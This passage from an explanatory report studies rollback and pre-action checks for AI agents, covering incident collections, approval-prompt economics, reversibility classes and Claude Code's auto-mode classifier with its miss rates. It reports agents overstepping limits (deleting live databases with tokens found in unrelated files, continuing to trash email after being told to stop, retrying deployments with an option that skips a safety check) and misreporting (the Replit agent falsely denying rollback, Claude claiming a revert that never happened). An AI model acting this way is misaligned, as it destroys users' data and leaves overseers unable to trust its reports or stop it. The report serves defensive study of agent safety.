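The results may mean that the code was about as good as before. Automated reviewers, which covered 84% of pull requests by the end, may have caught faults that people used to catch. But the results would look the same if the code had become worse and people had become less likely to notice its faults. If 10% of changes are faulty and developers notice and revert half of those, they revert 5% of all changes. If the faulty share doubles to 20% and they notice only a quarter, they still revert 5%.

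People at the company were reviewing code less closely. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research (2026)*, which covers 224 organisations active in AI, found that the number of comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines also fell between early 2024 and June 2026, to 36% of its earlier level for pull requests that used AI and to 46% for the rest. Reviewers with more code to read have less time for each line, though fewer comments could also mean cleaner code.

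Developers may also prefer a new fix to a revert, because a revert removes the good parts of a change along with the fault. He and colleagues estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer at the company grew 2.6 times, while pull requests of all kinds grew 1.8 times. They could not tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Their two-week check would miss fixes made later or by a colleague.

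When output is growing, a delay in detecting errors lowers the measured revert share, because this month's reverts apply to pull requests from earlier months, when there were fewer of them. If the number of pull requests grows by 10% a month and developers revert a constant share of them one month later, the measured share is about 9% too low. With a six-month delay, it is about 44% too low.

A flat revert rate is good evidence that obvious faults did not surge, but weak evidence about faults that take months to appear. Xia and Miller's data give some reason to worry about these slower faults. In projects that merged more pull requests without review, developers changed agent code sooner relative to human code, though the six project characteristics they tested, including this one, explained only 6% of the variation between projects. A company could learn more by having someone carefully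 review a random sample of changes merged six months earlier and count the faults nobody had reported.

### Why delay makes rollback harder

The visible sign of an error rarely shows where to roll back to. In the website example, the sign appeared at step 23, but the error was at step 2. Restoring the files and the conversation to step 22 would not have helped, because the agent would still have treated the wrong folder as the right one. The user first has to find the original error, which takes longer with every step in between.

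Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to just before its error would have been enough to fix only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated the mistake.

Later work also makes an error harder to undo. Over time, colleagues become more likely to edit the lines that a revert would change, and other code may come to depend on the faulty behaviour. If the developer in the payment example writes a monthly report that converts the refund amounts back into euros to make the totals look right, correcting `refunds.py` will break the report.

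Snapshots may also expire before anyone finds the error. The committed version of `refunds.py` remains available despite the delay, but an untracked file is less safe. Suppose the agent had overwritten `disputes.csv` with its editing tool, and a Claude Code checkpoint held the old notes. If the developer opens the file only once a quarter, the checkpoint will probably have passed its 30-day limit before she looks for the notes.

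Meanwhile, the effects outside the project accumulate. Suppose the shop refunds five €20 orders a day but pays out only 20 cents on each. The code needs a one-line fix whenever the developer notices the error. If she notices after one day, she owes five customers €99. If she notices after three weeks, she owes 105 customers €2,079, and some of them may have stopped buying from her.

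## Recorded losses that rollback did not repair

Some errors can no longer be repaired by the time anyone finds them, and a few of these become public. Three research groups have collected such reports from bug trackers, forums and the press, but only one recorded how much users recovered.

### Three collections of reports

Zhong and colleagues gathered their 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026, and 205 of them came from GitHub issues, the public pages where users report problems with a program. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm caused by an agent, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a flaw without demonstrated harm. The percentages below cover the 207 incidents and attacks, excluding reports that lacked the relevant detail.

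Overwriting was the most common form of damage (44%), for example when an agent replaced source code with placeholder text. Deletions made up 39% and leaked secrets 17%. In 42% of cases, the harm extended outside the project folder, to system files (15%), the user's own files (14%) and secrets (13%). One agent tried to delete a file named `~`, but the command line reads that character as the user's home directory, so the agent deleted that instead. A project's git history can't restore files outside the project folder.

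Where a report showed what the user could recover, 31% of cases were easy to repair, often with a single git command, and 29% took substantial effort, such as restoring from backups. In the remaining 40%, the user could not recover everything. Users lost all the affected data in 23% of cases, typically personal files with no backup, and part of it in 17%, such as uncommitted work.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, looked for harm during ordinary work and left out attacks. Three language models narrowed 16,586 GitHub issues about 13 AI models and coding tools to 789 candidates, which people then read, confirming 547 safety failures. They linked 170 of the failures to data loss and rated 326 as high or critical in severity. The top rating is meant for immediate, irreversible harm, but one of their examples is the deletion of about 3,000 lines of working code, which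 a commit could have made easy to undo.

In another of their top-rated cases, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small development dataset. The agent chose a database that cost $375 a month and duplicated services that already existed. The developer noticed six months later, when a $2,400 bill arrived for something that should have cost about $30. Shutting down the database stops further charges, but only a refund from the provider could recover the money already billed.

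*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) draws on the broadest search, covering 17 kinds of source, including security advisories and court records. Multiple reports of the same event were merged. The 487 records include incidents with self-driving machines and cases where a person acted on an AI's answer, so the registry is not limited to coding agents.

| Collection | What one entry is | Entries | How serious |
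|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | A public report of an agent mishandling files | 290 | 158 with confirmed harm |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | A GitHub issue about harm during ordinary use | 547 | 326 rated high or critical |
| Kumar and colleagues | A distinct event or vulnerability involving an AI system | 487 | 184 with real consequences for someone |

Adding the three totals would count some events more than once, because two of the collections draw heavily on GitHub issues about the same products.

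### PocketOS: a database and its backups

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. In a post on X, its founder describes what happened to its data in April 2026 (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in the company's test environment when a login failed. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, the virtual disk that holds a database, at the hosting company Railway.

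The agent needed an access token for Railway and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletions. The agent sent one request, and Railway deleted the live database without asking for confirmation. The backups that PocketOS could see were deleted too, because Railway kept them in the same volume. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. That is plausible, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted.

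The deletion happened on a Friday afternoon. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

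By 27 April, Crane reported that he had the data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as "apparently in full". Railway's own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*) says the company keeps separate off-site copies for disasters such as hardware failure, whether or not a customer has set up backups.

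Rollback first failed because PocketOS had no recorded prior state that it could restore itself. A backup that disappears with the original can undo a bad edit to the data but not the loss of the disk. Railway later recovered the data from an off-site copy, but too late for Saturday's customers. Faster discovery would not have prevented the weekend's disruption, since Crane noticed the loss almost at once and contacted Railway within ten minutes.

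Railway has since extended its 48-hour deletion delay to requests sent directly by a program, which used to take effect immediately. Volumes deleted through its website already had this delay, during which the customer can undo the deletion. Railway also delays the deletion of backups. A company that opens an archive database once a month could still miss the 48-hour window.

Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer used the same command by hand and deleted the wrong volume. In the forum thread (antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*), a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and nobody there mentioned an off-site copy. It is unclear whether Railway could have restored that volume too, or whether the publicity around PocketOS led it to try harder.

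The new rule does not cover commands run inside the database. A later customer lost live data to one (docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). The volume was intact, so Railway had no deletion to delay. A reply in the thread explained that Railway could not reverse individual database commands without the customer's own backups. Neither of these forum cases mentions an AI agent, but agents can run the same commands.

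Alexey Grigorev also relied on a provider to recover his data after Claude Code deleted the live systems behind his website. He upgraded to a faster support plan, and Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. Grigorev then added backups in more places and began testing daily that he could restore them. Crane's experience supports both precautions, because he learned what his backups covered only when he needed them.

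### Replit: the agent that denied a rollback was possible

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, had been using it to build an app for about nine days when its agent deleted the live database. He had declared a freeze on changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and almost as many of companies. Lemkin had not realised that the development version of the app used the same database as the live one.

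The agent falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) quotes a post in which Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, but in both accounts the data came back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's public documentation had described rollback as covering database changes, but SaaStr says the agent had no access to the internal documentation on the subject.

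The rollback in this case succeeded, although people often cite it as a permanent loss. The earlier state existed and Lemkin saw the damage quickly, but rollback depends on someone acting in time, and he almost didn't because he believed the agent. A rollback in Replit also discarded everything done after the chosen checkpoint, so if Lemkin had accepted the agent's answer and spent two weeks re-entering the records, restoring the old database would have erased that work. He told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's answer.

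Agents also make the opposite mistake, reporting a rollback that didn't happen. In one of the GitHub issues that Al Hasan and Biswas studied, a developer told Claude to add new code without changing any existing code, but it changed a settings file. When the developer objected, Claude claimed to have reverted the file and reported that the diff was empty, though the changes were still there. In both cases the user could have checked the agent's claim independently, by trying the rollback or by running the diff.

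The registry's 184 records of real harm include losses that someone later repaired, such as Lemkin's in the Replit case, so they are not a count of permanent losses. Kumar and colleagues use the Replit case as their example of an event with real consequences, in contrast to an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers had only demonstrated. That classification is reasonable, since Lemkin did lose his database for a time.

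Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones. According to its current documentation, both have a history, and rolling back to a checkpoint restores the development database along with the code (Replit).

### An inbox and an agent that would not stop

The best-known case not involving code is that of Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta. In February 2026 she connected her email to OpenClaw, an agent that carries out everyday tasks on a user's computer. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshot of what followed.

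Yue's real inbox was so large that the agent ran out of room for the conversation. When this happens, the harness replaces the older part of the conversation with a shorter summary, which is called compaction. The summary left out her instruction to wait. The agent then began moving everything older than mid-February to the trash, except for a list of messages it had decided to keep. Yue sent four messages within about three minutes, first asking what it was doing and then telling it to stop. It continued until she ran to the computer and stopped it there.

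Yue called her choice to move from the test inbox to the real one a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). But the underlying failure is not rare. Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports of a user's instruction dropping out of a long session in this way, and they note that a better model alone can't solve the problem, because it can't follow an instruction it no longer has.

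In this case the signal came while the damage was still growing, and Yue responded within minutes. Her response had no effect because she sent it through the same channel as her original instruction, and the agent was not acting on messages from that channel. Acting in time therefore requires both an alert user and a working way to stop the agent.

It is unclear whether Yue lost any email permanently. A speaker in Ahmed's article says the agent deleted her entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records an attempt to delete emails. The commands in the screenshot moved messages to the trash, and email services usually keep trashed messages for some weeks. Yue doesn't mention in her posts whether she restored them. The case is good evidence that an agent can ignore its user, but weak evidence of an irreversible loss. If the agent had been sending replies instead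 of sorting old mail, it could have done irreversible damage in three minutes.

### Leaked secrets

In the cases above, someone needed to recover lost data. When a password or key leaks, the owner still has it, but so do other people, and removing it from the git history does not take it away from them.

The owner of a published key has to replace it, update every program that uses it, and check what anyone did with the old one in the meantime. Suppose an agent publishes the key to an online shop's customer list at 2:00 pm and the developer cancels it at 2:25. A stranger who used the key at 2:10 still has the customers' names and home addresses, which the developer can't replace.

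The order of the repairs also matters. A developer who cleans up the git history before canceling the key leaves it working during the cleanup, and she may never cancel it if the project already looks repaired.

Leaks also tend to leave no sign, since reading a key doesn't change any files. Zhong and colleagues counted 21 reports that involved prompt injection, and an attacker who uses it has good reason to hide a leak.

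The damage a leaked key can do depends on what it gives access to. The token in the PocketOS case never left the company's computer, but it gave the agent power over everything in the account. Railway offered narrower tokens, such as ones limited to a single project, but Abdelwahab concedes that the process of creating a token did not make the choice clear. With a narrower token, the agent could not have deleted the live database, and a thief who found it could also have done less damage.

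### No denominator

None of the three collections shows how often agents cause losses, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without a loss. Zhong and colleagues found 158 confirmed incidents in about two years, during which coding agents reached millions of users. The reports are certainly far from complete, so the small number of incidents relative to users doesn't show that losses are rare.

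The mix of reports is also distorted, because users rarely write about damage they repaired in seconds. If users are ten times as likely to report a loss they can't fully repair as one they can, the 40% of reports that describe unrecoverable losses would correspond to about 6% of all losses (40 ÷ 10 = 4 unrecoverable losses for every 60 repairable ones, or 4 ÷ 64). The factor of ten is a guess, but any factor well above one shrinks the share considerably.

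Undiscovered errors and losses that a company settles privately with its customers have the opposite effect, because they are probably harder to repair than average. As an estimate for all of an agent's mistakes, the 40% is still more likely too high than too low, since small repairs are so common, but the reports alone are not enough to confirm this.

Claude Code accounts for 97 of the 290 reports, Codex for 61 and Cursor for 37. These counts can't be used to rank the products by safety, because they depend on how many people use each product, how they use it and whether its maker runs a public issue tracker.

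Kumar and colleagues examined the 336 registry records in which a generative AI system had itself acted. Real harm occurred in 8% of the records about assistants that ask for approval, 24% of those about partly autonomous systems, and 54% of those about fully autonomous ones. These figures are not strong evidence that approval prevents harm, because the difference largely reflects how events got into the registry. Most records about approval-based systems come from security researchers who reported a weakness before anyone was harmed, while many records about autonomous systems come from accidents. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading the difference as an effect of autonomy.

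Individual reports can also be wrong. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) checked 253 incident records against the most detailed sources available. They found that 168 were correct as written and 76 needed correction, usually to a number, date or model name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. In one of these, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation found human error. Posts by individual users are harder to check. In *CRITICAL BUG* (2026), for example, a user of Google's Antigravity agent reports irreversibly losing a whole drive, and no independent source confirms it.

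### Rebuilding incidents as experiments

Incident reports don't show how many attempts ended without harm, so they can't give a failure rate. Laboratory tests can measure a rate for a narrower question: how often an agent makes a known mistake when it faces the same situation. Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt 96 reported incidents as 108 offline tests, each paired with a version that differs only in the reported cause. A program checks the final state for harm, so the result does not depend on the agent's own account.

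In one experiment based on the Replit case, the agent has to fix a bug in a small app during a code freeze. The project's tests are connected to the live database, so running them wipes its records. Current models wiped the records this way in about half of the runs. In a matched version where the tests use a temporary database, the live records survived all 15 runs. A careful programmer would run the tests after fixing a bug, which helps explain why the models ran them.

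Across all tests, five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% when the researchers removed the hazard. Most of the original incidents involved no attacker. Of the 72 that caused real-world harm, 62 happened because an agent doing its assigned task missed an ordinary danger, such as a shared database.

Every one of these runs contained a trap that had already caught an agent once, so the 18% to 33% is not the rate at which agents cause harm in everyday work. If one task in 500 contained such a trap and the agent fell into it a quarter of the time, harm would occur in one task in 2,000. Nobody has measured how often everyday tasks contain such traps. The researchers also built the tests with AI agents, though a model from a different company reviewed each test.

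The tests measure damage at the end of a run, not whether a person could have repaired it. An agent that wipes the database in the rebuilt Replit case counts as having caused harm, although in the real case Lemkin got his records back. To learn how often losses stay unrepaired, someone would have to follow damaged projects until their owners recovered the data or gave up. Hosting companies could probably come closest to measuring this. Railway, for example, could count how many deletions its customers undo within the 48-hour limit and how many customers ask for help after it.

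## Deciding which actions still need a check beforehand

Rollback can't repair every loss, but a prompt before every action brings back the interruptions that users wanted to escape. A mixed arrangement lets the agent take reversible actions freely and requires a check before the rest. Such arrangements were still unusual in 2025. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) described inspecting only the final result as the dominant strategy in agent products. To decide which actions to check beforehand, a user needs to know when a check is worth the interruption and which actions could still be undone if a later check found a problem.

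### When an approval prompt pays for itself

A prompt costs the user time. Ten seconds of a developer's work at $72 an hour comes to $0.20. Call this cost c. The benefit depends on five other quantities:

- p is the chance that the action is an error.
- q is the chance that the user catches the error at the prompt.
- d is the chance that a later check repairs it.
- R is the cost of that repair.
- H is the loss if nobody repairs it.

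Without a prompt, an error costs R with probability d and H otherwise, so the expected loss per action is p·[d·R + (1 − d)·H]. A prompt removes the share q of this loss and adds the cost c. The prompt is therefore worth showing when

c < q·p·[d·R + (1 − d)·H]

The table applies the formula to invented figures.

| | Edit to a tracked file | Deletion in a live database | Same deletion, approved out of habit |
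|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the prompt (c) | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Chance of error (p) | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Chance the prompt catches it (q) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Chance of later repair (d) | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair cost (R) | $5 | No repair possible | No repair possible |
| Loss without repair (H) | $100 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Value of the prompt | $0.07 | $25 | $0.25 |

A faulty edit costs $14.50 on average (0.9 × $5 + 0.1 × $100). One edit in 100 is faulty and the prompt catches half of those, so prompting before each edit saves about 7 cents per edit, less than the prompt costs. The prompt before the deletion saves $25 because a single wrong deletion is so expensive. If the user approves almost everything out of habit, that prompt saves only 25 cents, barely more than it costs.

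Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a measurement of q. A research vendor replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Testers with nothing of their own at stake may pay less attention than the owner of a live database. Even at 5%, though, the deletion prompt would be worth $2.50. With that q and the same cost, the prompt is worthwhile if more than one deletion in 12,500 is an error, so the user doesn't need a precise value for p.

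The formula treats each prompt separately, but routine prompts may make the important ones less effective. Fifty prompts for tracked edits would cost $10 and prevent about $3.60 in losses. If they also cut the chance of catching a bad deletion from 17% to 5%, they would reduce the value of the deletion prompt by $6. The study doesn't establish that the number of prompts caused the decline, since testers also get tired over time.

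Users already try to decide for themselves which actions need a check, often badly. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that pre-approves certain shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, including ones that delete files or send data. Users rejected only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. They probably rejected some plans over taste or approach rather than danger, but people evidently do exercise judgement when a decision covers a whole piece of work.

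### Two classifications of agent actions

Estimating the chance of repair separately for every action would be impractical, so researchers sort actions into classes. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four: idempotent actions, such as reading a file, which leave the outside world unchanged; reversible actions; compensable actions, such as booking a ticket that can be cancelled for a fee; and irreversible actions, such as settling a financial transaction.

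The name "idempotent" is misleading. Mathematically, an action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a file also meets that condition, so it is the requirement that nothing changes that rules out deletions.

Zhai and colleagues use the classes to work out what happens when a user changes her instructions midway. An earlier action that conflicts with the new instructions needs no repair if it is idempotent, and must be undone if it is reversible. If it is compensable, some loss is unavoidable, and if it is irreversible, the agent can no longer fully satisfy the request. These results follow from the definitions, not from observing agents, but they show why a more capable model can't make up for an irreversible action it has already taken. Better tools can help, and so can doing the work in a better order. In the payment example, the agent could have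 waited to send any real email until the developer had reviewed the upgrade.

They also rate each task by the share of available tools that are idempotent or reversible, and argue that a low share means more actions with unavoidable consequences. That holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent with one file reader and one payment tool has a share of 50%, but it may read 39 files for every payment it makes.

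Waghmare and Sufi proposed five Reversibility Classes and a suggested policy for each.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the user can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
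| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or offset the effect | Never act without the user's authorisation |

The definition of R1 requires more than a backup. Someone other than an administrator must be able to restore the old value from the log, and no stranger must have read the changed file before it is restored.

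The two systems classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended message to outsiders in R4, since nobody can make the recipients forget it. When deciding whether to require a prompt, the label matters less than what recipients might do before the correction arrives. The risk of a typo in a newsletter hardly justifies a prompt, but the risk of sending 1,900 false notices of failed payments does.

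### From classes to fewer prompts

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. They put 62% of the tools in R0, 21% in R4, and the other 88 tools in the three middle classes. They wrote this draft registry themselves with AI assistance, and no independent group has checked it.

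The only review so far was by Sufi, one of the two authors, who rated 148 of a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. His ratings matched the registry for 75 tools (50.7%) and were higher for 67. In the registry, 65 of the sampled tools were in R0 or R1, the classes that can run without asking, while he placed 31 there. The sample deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool, where disagreement is likely, so the match rate across the whole registry might be higher.

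Some of the differences came from assumptions about who could carry out a recovery and whether an outsider might have seen the change. Both depend on the user's situation, not on the tool, so a fixed list can't settle them. MCP also lets a tool's maker mark it as read-only or destructive, but it has no mark for compensation. For 61 of the 481 tools that Waghmare and Sufi could compare, using these marks instead of the registry would have changed whether the user was asked.

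The researchers then replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two benchmarks and counted where their guard would have asked for approval. The guard asks before any action rated R2 or higher and, once the agent has read data, before any action that could send data to an address the user has not approved. Classification did not reduce the number of prompts in the 1,209 runs without an attack. The guard would have asked 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes.

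The guard would have caught more attacks than the simple rule. In 29 runs, a planted attack reached its goal and the researchers could identify the action responsible. The guard would have asked before that action in all 29 runs, and the simple rule in 18. All 11 additional catches depend on counting a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

Classifying actions can mainly avoid prompts for restorable changes, and these runs probably contained few of those. One of the benchmarks simulates customer service for airlines, shops and telephone companies, where an agent mostly changes other people's bookings and orders. Classification could avoid more prompts for a coding agent that edits tracked files all day, but the replay did not include one.

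A stricter policy refuses every action that has no acceptable way to undo it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho et al., 2026) gives each action a score from 0 to 1 based on a handwritten list of ways to undo it. A cancellation fee lowers the score, and a sequence of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. In the paper's tests, POLAR refused anything that scored below 0.80.

The POLAR evaluation covered six models on airline, retail and telephone tasks, which makes 18 combinations. POLAR raised the average task score in eight of them. The small model Llama 3.1 8B improved from 0.29 to 0.47 on airline tasks, while the larger gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21 on retail tasks. One likely reason for the drop is that customers often want an action that can't be undone, such as a final cancellation. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so they don't show whether the refusals were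 worth it. Still, the results suggest that it is better to check irreversible actions beforehand than to forbid them.

### Compensation and its limits

Suppose the shop in the payment example charges a customer €80 twice. The agent can't remove the second charge from the bank's records, but it can issue an €80 refund. The customer's statement then shows both charges and the refund, and the balance is right again.

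Refunding a second charge may correct only the customer's balance. If the charge overdrew the account, the customer may owe the bank a fee that the refund does not cover. Waghmare and Sufi argue more generally that being able to refund a charge does not show that its consequences are limited. A refund also requires someone to notice the error, know whom to pay, and act while the customer's card or account still exists.

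The refund is also a new action that can fail. If the shop uses the faulty line in `refunds.py`, the customer gets 80 cents instead of €80. If the agent restarts and repeats the refund, the shop loses €80.

The standard way to organise compensation is the saga, a pattern from 1980s database research. The programmer divides a long operation into steps and writes a compensating step for each one in advance. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but then can't rent a car, the saga cancels the hotel and then the flight, though each cancellation may still incur a fee.

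In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) reviewed 38 coding harnesses and other systems for running agents, along with 12 research systems. None of the 38 lets an agent compensate for its effects on outside services, though two undo some of their own internal records when a later step fails. Six of the research systems describe compensation, and three tested it on benchmarks.

Hapuarachchi also found 128 public reports of people using a recovery feature in real work. Nineteen described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, and the rest were unclear. Most of the evidence came from GitHub issues, so these counts can't be treated as failure rates. AI agents did the initial classification and Hapuarachchi checked the final labels. Hapuarachchi had also co-written one of the research systems.

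Research on agents has also paid little attention to rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Only 27 of them (6%) provide any rollback mechanism, and none reports how often recovery succeeds or what it costs. Many of the others study topics such as memory retrieval and had no need for rollback, so the 6% is not the share of agent products that have it. Some of the 27 roll back only the agent's own memory or workflow, so fewer than 27 can roll back outside effects.

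### How auto mode divides the work

Claude Code's auto mode, which is widely used, checks some actions beforehand and lets others run without a check. According to Anthropic, it applies the user's own rules first, but ignores broad ones, such as those that allow any Python program. It then lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, except certain protected files, without further checks. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier.

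Anthropic exempts project edits as "reviewable via version control", which assumes a high d in the formula. For untracked files, only the session's checkpoints support that assumption. Running the classifier on every edit would add little protection against faulty code anyway, because it checks for actions that go beyond what the user authorised, and an edit that confuses euros with cents in a refund line is still authorised.

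The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not see the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve an action, or the results of tool calls, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. A quick first stage flags suspicious actions, and a second stage reasons about them. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

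Anthropic designed the classifier partly around an internal log of agent misbehaviour. In the logged cases, an agent deleted branches on the server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes these to "overeager" behaviour, in which the agent tries to help but takes a step the user did not intend.

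The requests in other examples adapted from the log were ordinary. A user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. After a login error, an agent began searching settings files for other access tokens, much as the agent that deleted the PocketOS database had done. When a safety check stopped a deployment, an agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

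Later the classifier stopped an agent from publishing an internal report on a public code-sharing site after an upload failed. It also blocked a command to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of containers. In the same session, the agent had queued deletions that would have ended training runs on hundreds of graphics processors.

In March 2026, Anthropic listed pushing directly to the main branch among the actions that the classifier blocks. According to its current documentation, the classifier now allows such pushes by default if they go to the repository the user is working in, but still checks what they contain. A revert can correct the main branch, but if the project publishes that branch automatically, customers may receive a faulty change before anyone reads the diff.

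The classifier also takes the user's words into account. Saying "you can force-push" is not enough to permit a forced push, because the user has to name the branch. If the user says "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes, but only while that instruction remains in the conversation, which it rereads each time. Compaction can remove the instruction, as it did in the Yue inbox incident, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any action that must never happen.

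### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic published the first error rates in March and further tests in August.

| Test | Classifier's errors |
|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands from the study of paid testers | Missed 11% |
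| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | Missed 7%, down from 12% |

If an agent takes 40 actions in a session and 0.4% of them are wrongly blocked, about one session in six would include a wrong block. That is a small nuisance, since the agent can usually find another way. The 17% miss rate is more worrying, but it is based on only about nine missed actions, and a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 9% to 30%.

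The second stage lowers the rate of wrong blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% but raises the share of missed overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic chose this balance, but a user who works only on live systems might prefer the stricter first stage alone.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not authorise a forced push. Changes to the classifier's instructions did not solve this without doing more harm than good.

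In the study of paid testers, the classifier caught 89% of the planted commands, while the testers caught 13.6%. It blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved, and testers refused six that it allowed. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, which made them easier for a program that judges text to recognise. Overeager actions are harder to recognise because they look like reasonable ways to solve the problem.

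Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that serious harm the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, and people doing risky work may prefer manual approval, so the classifier may not explain the whole difference.

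Anthropic sells the product and designed or commissioned all of these tests. The results support using the classifier instead of prompts that people approve without reading. They provide much less evidence about how the classifier compares with a user who reads a few important prompts carefully, and Anthropic still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Running a command before judging it

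The text of a command may not reveal its effects. Each project defines `make clean` for itself, so the command could delete only old build files or it could delete the source code and the git history. Claude Code partly addresses this problem by checking for uncommitted work before commands such as `git reset --hard` and passing the result to the classifier.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, go further with CAPER, a system that saves a snapshot of the agent's container, then runs the command there with the network switched off. CAPER records any files the command changed, secrets it read and connections it attempted, and condenses these into a short report. A second model compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves, CAPER keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. Otherwise, CAPER restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

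Wu, Chen and colleagues tested CAPER on 102 tasks they built to expose the weakness of judging commands by their text. In each task, a harmless-looking command ran a destructive tool. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with CAPER and in 35% to 94% with six existing systems, including auto mode. When the same commands ran a harmless version of the tool, CAPER blocked them in only 1% of cases. On SABER, a benchmark of 682 tasks by other researchers, harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with CAPER and in at least 14.8% with the other systems. Each system attempted each task only once.

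In the payment example, CAPER's report would have listed the deletion of `disputes.csv` and the mailing script's failed attempts to connect before any customer received an email. The second model would still have had to recognise both as outside the request. This kind of check works because the container can hold the effects and discard them. To actually send the receipts or delete rows from a live database, the agent has to reach a system that the snapshot does not cover. Unless that system offers a preview, someone has to judge the action before its effects exist.

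## Why a single laboratory session misses after-the-fact checking

In most experiments on how people supervise agents, each participant works with an agent once, for between ten minutes and two hours. That is long enough to study approval prompts, which users answer within seconds, but later checks can happen after the session ends. A developer may read the diff that evening, hear from a colleague a few days later and receive a customer's complaint the following month.

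### Four studies of people supervising agents

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, gave 248 online participants six everyday tasks, such as repaying a credit card debt and booking a flight. An agent drafted a plan for each task and then carried it out in a simulation. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, approve or correct each step, do both or do neither. The study took about half an hour and measured the quality of the plans, the accuracy of the results, and whether participants trusted plans and results only when they were correct. Plausible plans misled many participants. No more than 10% of any group correctly judged the flawed plan for booking a television repair.

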